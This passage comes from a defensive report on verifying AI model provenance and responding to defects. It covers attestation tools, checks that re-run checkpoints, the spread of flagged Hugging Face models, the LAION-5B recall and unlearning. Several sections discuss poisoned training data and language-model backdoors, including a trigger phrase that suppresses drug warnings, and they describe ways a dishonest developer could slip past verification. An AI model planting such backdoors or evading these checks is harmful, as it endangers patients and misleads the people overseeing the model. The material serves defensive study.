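AICert, a tool from the French company Mithril Security, relies on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that logs which software a machine has loaded. The company's *AICert v1.0* describes how the tool takes the settings for a fine-tuning run and produces a certificate that ties the output weights to hashes of the inputs. The company overstates what this certificate can do when it says a developer can use it to prove that a model was not trained on copyrighted data. The hash only identifies the dataset, so someone still has to inspect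 the data itself. The tool's documentation also calls the certificate irrefutable, but the company's *AICert tech overview* is more careful, noting that users have to trust AICert's own operating system, server and checking program, and that the cloud company provides the TPM in virtual form.

AIBoMGen has the most obvious point of trust, since the platform's operator could sign anything. To stop customers from tampering with the record, the platform doesn't let them run their own code. They upload data and a model and choose settings, and the platform runs one of a few fixed training procedures. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer-protection agency could back such a service. They call the current system a proof of concept and acknowledge that poisoned data in a valid format would pass its checks.

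Poisoned data would also get past the hardware systems, because the processor would sign an accurate record of training on it. Hardware signatures protect against an intruder who changes the training process without the developer's knowledge, and they make it harder for a developer to lie about which files it used.

Unlike an intruder, a dishonest developer has physical access to the machine. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks, such as intercepting data on its way to memory, and Duddu and colleagues assume the signing key stays secret. These assumptions are easier to accept when a large cloud company runs the computers than when the developer keeps them in its own building. The largest models must all be trained across many machines, which Chantasantitam and colleagues leave to future work.

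### Re-running parts of the training

Another approach needs no special chip. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose that the developer save enough of the run for someone else to repeat pieces of it:

1. The developer hashes every training example, combines the hashes with a small random number and hashes the result. This gives a seed that determines both the starting weights and the order of the data.
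2. During training, the developer saves the weights at regular intervals. These saved copies are called checkpoints.
3. The verifier receives the data, code, settings and checkpoints, and confirms that the seed matches the data.
4. The verifier tests whether each checkpoint fits the data that the developer says came just before it.
5. The verifier picks some segments, re-runs the training from one checkpoint to the next and compares the results.

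The seed makes it hard to invent a training history for a finished model. A developer could otherwise pick starting weights close to the final ones, or arrange the data to push the model towards them. Changing a single character in the dataset D changes the data order completely, so the saved checkpoints no longer match.

The fourth step, like Kuditipudi and colleagues' test of parentage, relies on a model's memory of an example fading as training continues. In tests on GPT-2 and on Pythia models with up to 1 billion weights, a small sample of the data was enough to show the effect. The check exposed a developer who joined two separate runs, and one who filled the gap between them with invented checkpoints. Checking 1% of the data this way would take about 1.3% as much computation as the original training.

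That figure is often attractive, but it excludes re-running any of the training. The GPT-2 run had 18 segments, so repeating one would add another 5.6% of the training compute. Shorter segments reduce the compute needed for each check but require more storage. For a model with 7 billion weights, 1,000 checkpoints would take up at least 14 terabytes.

Re-running a segment of training never produces exactly the same weights, so the verifier measures the distance between the re-run's weights and the developer's, and divides it by how far the weights moved during the segment. If they moved 10 units and the two results are 0.2 apart, the error is 2%. *SciCheck* (2026) sets the tolerance by having verifiers re-run segments of their own honest training. If their largest error was 1% and they allow three times that, the limit is 3% and this segment passes. In *SciCheck*, the developer also learns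 which randomly chosen segments will be checked only after committing to the checkpoints, and so can't limit any falsification to the unchecked segments.

### How many segments to check

If a developer falsified k of n segments and the verifier checks m at random, the chance of missing every false one is about:

(1 − k/n)^m

If 20 of 1,000 segments are false and the verifier checks 100 at random, the chance that it misses every false one is about 0.98^100, or 13%. The exact figure is 12%, because the verifier doesn't check the same segment twice. Getting the chance below 5% takes about 150 checks, or 15% of the compute used for training. If only one segment is false, a verifier that makes 100 checks will miss it 90% of the time.

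The formula holds only if a re-run always exposes a false segment. If a re-run exposes one only half the time, k must be replaced with k/2, and 100 checks miss all 20 false segments about 37% of the time. Even checking every segment won't find a change small enough to stay within the tolerance, so the choice of tolerance can matter more than the number of checks.

Choi and colleagues caught a developer who secretly added 5% of extra data to one segment, but poisoning can easily involve much less. If the run that gave a 13-billion-weight model its gibberish backdoor had 1,000 segments of 260 million tokens each, all 250 poisoned documents together would make up only 0.16% of one segment. Choi and colleagues say their method can't yet detect backdoors inserted through small additions of data or small direct edits to the weights. A developer might also hide a larger change by using a lower learning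 rate than it reported, which makes the weights move less.

So the method is better suited to catching large lies, such as leaving out a whole dataset or claiming far less training than took place. That could still be useful to a regulator, or to a buyer checking for a hidden base model. The method doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of the data as it trains and nobody can commit to that data beforehand. Today's AI agents get much of their training through reinforcement learning.

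### Repeating the steps that can be repeated

Cesarano and Monperrus propose treating the parts of the process separately. Preparing data, saving files and quantising can all give identical results each time, so an outsider can repeat them and compare hashes. Only the training step then needs an attestation or a partial re-run. For model C, the division would look like this:

| Step | Can someone repeat it exactly? | Evidence to ask for |
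|---|---|---|
| Collect the pages in D | No, because websites change | A saved copy and a dated Merkle root |
| Filter D and cut it into tokens | Yes, with the same programs and settings | The settings and the root before and after |
| Fine-tune A on D to make B | No | A hardware-signed record, or checkpoints to re-run |
| Quantise B to make C | Yes, with the same build, settings and calibration file | All of these, so that the hashes can be compared |

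The last row is the easiest to complete, judging by Liu and Tsai's tests. If the uploader wanted to keep the calibration file private, a hardware-signed record could replace the comparison. Chantasantitam and colleagues quantised an 8-billion-weight Llama model inside PAL\*M, and the record added 39 seconds to a job that took under 14 minutes.

An exact match at the last step would rule out the person who quantised B as the source of a problem. The firm could then concentrate on B's makers and on A.

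### Cost and secrecy

Verifying a model's training by re-running it usually requires the developer to hand over the data, weights and code, which many companies won't do. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that training methods can be trade secrets, that data licences may forbid disclosure and that openness can expose a developer to lawsuits. Choi and colleagues suggest doing the checks on an isolated cluster that both sides trust. The verifier would also need hardware that can reproduce the run.

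Hardware-signed records reveal less, because they can contain hashes instead of the data. But a buyer who has never seen the dataset can't judge it from its hash. Duddu and colleagues suggest letting a trusted organisation examine the dataset and vouch for its quality. The buyer would then only have to check that the hash in the training record matches the one the organisation approved.

In principle, a zero-knowledge proof would be better still, because it proves mathematically that someone carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the private inputs. But such proofs require a lot of computation. Chantasantitam and colleagues cite a 2024 system that needs about 15 minutes for a single training step of VGG11, an image classifier. *OVIG* describes such proofs as still too computationally demanding for routine training of large models, and instead checks differences in the gradients,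 the adjustments computed at each step.

Few developers seem to offer any of this evidence. Most of the systems described here are research prototypes, and Cesarano and Monperrus wrote in April 2026 that neither hardware attestation nor statistical checking of re-runs existed at the scale of the largest training runs. They expect developers to disclose more only if regulation or contracts require it. A's maker, for example, has little reason to reopen a huge training run for one small customer.

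B is a more realistic target, because fine-tuning takes little compute. In the PAL\*M tests, fine-tuning an adapter for the 8-billion-weight Llama model on about 52,000 examples took four and a half hours on one GPU. If B's makers did something similar and would share D, their settings and a few checkpoints, the clinic firm could repeat the whole run in an afternoon instead of sampling segments. The weights would probably differ slightly, and the firm would have to run the training more than once to learn how much difference is normal.

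## Finding and replacing what a defect has reached

Even if the clinic firm repeats B's fine-tuning and gets a close match, someone may later find a fault in A. Everyone who built on A would then need to hear about it and move to a replacement. For ordinary software packages, much of this is automatic. A public advisory names the bad versions, and tools such as Dependabot check each project's packages against it. Models have no comparable system yet.

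### How far flagged models have spread

In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) started with the 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI's database listed as security risks in January 2026. They searched GitHub for each model's exact name and used Hugging Face's records to find derivatives and hosted applications.

| Where the flagged models appeared | Flagged models | What used them |
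|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 5,040 repositories, with 21,313 mentions |
| GitHub projects that publish packages, mostly container images | 68 | 185 packages |
| Declared parents of other models | 136 | 419 derivatives, downloaded 22,963 times |
| Hugging Face Spaces | 657 | 1,239 applications |

A flag means that a scanner found a risk, but it doesn't prove harm. The most frequently mentioned model is a tiny one that Hugging Face made for automated tests. Finding a model's name in a program doesn't show that anyone runs that part of the code. But the search missed private code and any name that a program assembles as it runs, and the count of 419 derivatives includes only declared ones.

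Nguyen and colleagues then examined how 817 of the repositories use the models. They converted 1,156 Python files into graphs of how data and decisions flow through the code, and used an algorithm to find the most common structures around each model's name. After removing duplicates, they had 195 patterns, none of which contained a hash comparison, a signature check or any other check of provenance. Some programs tested a condition before loading the model, but only to choose between models or to see whether a copy was already on the disk.

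This is good evidence that such checks are uncommon, but it doesn't show that nobody makes them, because the algorithm looked only for frequent patterns. The researchers also removed most text values from the graphs, so a developer who pinned a model by writing a commit hash in the loading command would probably have looked the same as one who didn't.

Of the 554 places examined where programs load flagged models, 553 matched the conditions for the flagged vulnerability. In 261 cases, the developer had left out or switched off an available safeguard. Some of these are less dangerous than they sound, because current versions of PyTorch restrict pickle files unless the developer turns the restriction off.

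Programs written with many frameworks fetch their models through the same few Hugging Face functions. Nguyen and colleagues suggest making these functions warn developers who request a flagged model. This would reach many people with little work, but not those who already have the files.

### One model and its 24 derivatives

The model that Nguyen and colleagues call lxyuan/distilbert-student classifies the sentiment of text in several languages. It has more than 655,000 downloads, and 449 GitHub repositories and 82 Spaces refer to it. Five of the repositories publish container images that include it, so people can install the model without seeing its name.

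Protect AI flagged the model because its pickle file could run code during loading. Developers have fine-tuned it into 24 declared derivatives, which have been downloaded 11,925 times in total. Only four of the 24 have switched to safetensors. Nobody had scanned most of the others, but several triggered warnings about their pickle files. Nguyen and colleagues take this as a sign that the vulnerability may have spread.

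That inference is uncertain because fine-tuning normally ends with the developer's own software writing a new file, so code hidden in the parent's pickle file would not usually end up in the derivative. The people at risk are those who loaded the parent, including whoever fine-tuned it. A backdoor in the weights, however, could pass to all 24 derivatives, including the four in safetensors, without harming the computer of anyone who loaded them. Someone tracing a defect therefore needs to know whether it is in the file's code or its weights before deciding whom to warn.

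### The recall of LAION-5B

In December 2023, Thiel's *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* reported that LAION-5B included child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Thiel's methods included matching images against fingerprints of known illegal pictures. 404 Media gives the total as 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside organisations had confirmed 1,008.

LAION withdrew the dataset at once and urged everyone who had a copy to delete it or remove the suspect links. It could not enforce this because the copies were on other people's computers. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* notes that it is hard to clean an open dataset or stop its distribution when no central body hosts the data.

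The repair took eight months. Two child-protection organisations gave LAION about 16 million hashes of known child sexual abuse material, and Thiel supplied more. LAION compared these with hashes of the images in its dataset, which it had computed in early 2023 to guard against Carlini and colleagues' poisoning attack, so it could find matches without opening any pictures.

LAION removed 2,236 links, which it calls an upper bound because many were probably dead. The bound covers only material the organisations had already catalogued, and exact hashes would have missed resized or recompressed copies.

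The main cleaned version leaves out about 65 million entries, nearly all of them links that automatic filters had flagged as risky. Because so many are missing, people can clean an old copy by comparing it with the new one without the differences revealing which few links were illegal.

Thiel's report recommended withdrawing, where feasible, the models already trained on LAION-5B, but Cesarano and Monperrus point out that no software connected the dataset to the models derived from it. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Thiel was still calling for the withdrawal of "tainted models" in August 2024. That week, the AI company Runway took an old version of Stable Diffusion off Hugging Face, days after a researcher asked why it was still there. Runway described this as a planned retirement of unmaintained models.

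Stable Diffusion 1.5 remained available. Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* offers a file for testing older software, with the same hash as Runway's, and a second copy at lower precision. A blocklist containing the original hash would catch only the first file.

Nair, a developer, explained that some programs using the old name still worked, but only if the computer had a saved copy of Runway's repository. The hosting company DeepInfra now redirects requests for *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5* to a different model, citing low usage. A program that uses this service keeps producing images, so its owner may not notice the switch.

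### Why deleting the data does not repair the model

Removing an example from a dataset doesn't remove its effect on the weights. Take a model with a single weight that starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each training example. An example of 10 moves it to 5, and an example of 20 then moves it to 12.5. If the developer now deletes the first example from the dataset, the weight is still 12.5.

Subtracting the first example's contribution doesn't work either. That example moved the weight by 5, so subtracting it gives 12.5 − 5 = 7.5, but a model trained only on the second example would have ended at 10. The results differ because the first example changed the starting point for the second. In a real model, every step depends in this way on all the earlier ones.

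**Retraining** from scratch without the bad data is the reliable remedy, if the developer can identify all of that data. It is also the most expensive. Restarting from a checkpoint that predates the first bad example saves little when the bad examples are scattered at random. With 250 poisoned documents, the first would appear on average 1/251 of the way through training, so the developer would have to repeat more than 99% of the run. If the bad data was only in B's fine-tuning set, B's makers could start again from A, which costs far less.

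A developer can prepare for deletions by splitting the data into, say, 20 parts, training a separate model on each and combining their answers. Removing one example then means retraining one model, or about 5% of the work. But 250 poisoned documents spread at random would almost certainly reach all 20 parts, so every model would need retraining. Each model is also trained on less data, which can make it worse.

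Most proposals for large models involve approximate unlearning, in which the developer continues training the finished model so that it does badly on the unwanted material but still does well on everything else. This takes much less compute than retraining. But as with removing a backdoor, passing the tests doesn't show that the behaviour has gone, because another prompt or a little more fine-tuning may bring it back.

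Quantisation can undo part of a repair in models like C. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.31 to 0.33, and the quantised version stores weights in steps of 0.1. Both values round to 0.3, so the change is lost. Whoever quantises a repaired model should test the quantised copy again.

As of 2026, approximate unlearning is best treated as a way to make a known fault less likely. It suits an urgent fix while the model is being retrained, or a fault that the application can also block. It is not good evidence that the data no longer has any influence on the model.

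Removing the data may also leave the unwanted ability in place. Partnership on AI (2024) attributes the high risk of Stable Diffusion 1.5 partly to illegal images in its training data and partly to that data's mix of explicit images of adults and ordinary images of children. If the second cause matters, retraining without LAION's 2,236 links would not have been enough.

Neither remedy changes the copies people have already downloaded. B and C also keep their old weights until someone rebuilds them, even if A's maker releases a repaired A.

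### Systems that break without an attack

Replacing a defective component can introduce new faults, because the parts of an AI system depend on one another in ways that no package manager checks. For example, an adapter made for the original model may behave unpredictably on the repaired one.

Search indexes have a similar weakness. To find relevant documents, many systems use an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The index stores each document's list, which the system compares with the list for the user's question. The comparison works only if the same model produced both lists.

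Suppose the old model gives a page on penicillin allergy the numbers (1, 0) and a page on parking (0, 1). If a new model gives a question about penicillin the numbers (0, 1), the search returns the parking page. The software usually reports an error if the new model's lists of numbers differ in length from the old ones, but if the length is the same, it keeps returning poor results.

Cesarano and Monperrus describe a system whose answers got worse in the same two weeks that its owner rebuilt the index, tightened a filter and edited the prompt. Response times and error rates looked normal, and nobody could tell which change was responsible. Cesarano and Monperrus recommend keeping a lockfile for the whole system that also records which parts must match, and labelling each answer with the versions of the model, prompt, index and filter that produced it. They say mainstream serving software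 does not label answers this way yet, but a small firm can add the labels to its own logs.

### When the provider changes the model

A firm that uses a hosted model can't keep a copy of the weights, so it depends on the provider for a stable version. In the best-known study of how such models change, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reports that, in the first version of the paper, GPT-4 correctly recognised 97.6% of 500 prime numbers in March and only 2.4% in June.

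AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. The critics tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". In their view, the model's behaviour had changed but not its ability.

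Chen and colleagues later repeated the test with 500 primes and 500 composites, and accuracy fell from 84.0% for the March version to 51.1% for the later one. The March score seems too high for a model that only guessed. The choice of composites probably explains the difference. The critics left out numbers with a factor below 30, whereas about four-fifths of all composites in the range Chen and colleagues used are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The March version may have recognised those and guessed on the rest.

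The June version also did not follow an instruction to reason step by step, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four. On coding questions, it added text around the code, so a program that ran the answer directly would have failed even if the code was right. A firm whose product was built on the March version would have had much the same problem whether the model's behaviour or its ability had changed.

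Cesarano and Monperrus aren't quite right to cite this episode as one in which users had no earlier version to return to. Chen and colleagues compared two dated versions that OpenAI offered to developers at the time, though OpenAI kept such versions for only a few months.

Providers now make clearer promises. Anthropic states that it does not change the weights or configuration behind an existing model name and releases updates under new names, except that some short names for its older models point to the latest dated version. Google Cloud has also offered names that always point to the newest stable model. Such names are convenient for experiments but unsuitable for a tested product. Customers can't hash a hosted model to confirm that it is unchanged, so it is worth running the same test questions every week or so.

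A customer who stays on a fixed model version can use it only until the provider retires it. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, three months for specialised and image models, and perhaps only two weeks for previews. It may give less notice for safety or legal reasons. OpenAI's page on these notice periods lists three months between notice and shutdown for GPT-4.1, so planning for six seems optimistic. When OpenAI shuts down a base model, customers' fine-tuned versions of it stop working too.

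Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before a model is retired, and the notice for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2026 gave exactly 60. Requests to a retired model fail, which at least makes the change obvious. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of retired models, but not to giving customers access to them. Customers who use its models through Amazon Bedrock or the Google-managed version of the service have to check those companies' retirement dates.

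### A response plan for the clinic firm

Suppose the firm has installed C in 40 clinics when A's maker announces a fault. Because A was trained on poisoned pages, it leaves out drug warnings when a patient's notes contain a certain phrase. The firm has never downloaded A, but C may have inherited the fault through B.

The firm should switch C off in every clinic that day, without waiting for proof that C is affected, because a missing drug warning could injure someone and doctors can write letters themselves for a while. The firm can then check how much it can explain from its records.

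| Question | Can the firm's records answer it? |
|---|---|
| Which products contain a descendant of A? | Yes for C, relying on what B's makers and C's uploader declared |
| Which clinics have C? | Yes, from the hashes of the installed files |
| Did B come from the faulty version of A? | No, the firm must ask B's makers |
| Did A generate training data for the firm's other models? | No, the entry says "unknown" |
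| Which past letters did C write? | Only if the firm stored C's hash with each letter |

If B's makers don't reply, the firm could compare C's weights with the different versions of A. If the versions are too similar to tell which one C came from, the firm should assume it was one with the defect.

It can also test C directly by writing patient notes that contain the phrase and should lead to a warning. If C leaves out the warning in 2% of such letters, 150 test letters give about a 95% chance of at least one omission. One omission is enough to reject C. A test with no omissions is less useful, because A's maker may not have found every phrase that triggers the fault.

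**Rolling back** helps only if the earlier system doesn't share the fault. If the firm's previous model was another copy of B, restoring it would change the hash but leave the fault in place. The firm therefore needs a fallback from a different family, which it should choose and test before any emergency. It should store its own copies of the model, the tokenizer, the chat template, the prompts, the settings and the packages that load the model, because a download may not be available when it is needed. Stable Diffusion 1.5, for example, disappeared from its usual address.

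Some of the saved packages may now have known vulnerabilities. The firm should update those and rerun its tests before sending the fallback to the clinics, even though this takes longer than restoring everything as it was.

For the permanent replacement, A's maker has to release a repaired model, B's makers have to fine-tune it again, and someone has to quantise the result. If the firm has D and the training settings, it can do the last two steps itself. The replacement is a new model, so the old test results no longer apply. The firm should run the old and new versions on the same notes, compare the letters, and test the quantised copy with the phrase that caused the trouble. Installing it in two clinics first would limit the harm from anything the tests miss.

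Meanwhile, the clinics have to look for patients C has already affected. They can search their notes for the phrase and have doctors check the matching letters. If C has written 200,000 letters and the phrase appears in 0.5% of the notes, the doctors would have 1,000 letters to read. If nobody recorded which letters C drafted, they would also have to read matching letters that people wrote.

The firm should tell C's uploader and Hugging Face what it found, since other users of C may not know that it descends from A. It should also block C's hash on its own systems, so that a clinic restoring an old backup can't bring the model back. The block won't catch other copies of B, so the firm needs to check whether A or B is among a new model's declared parents before approving it.
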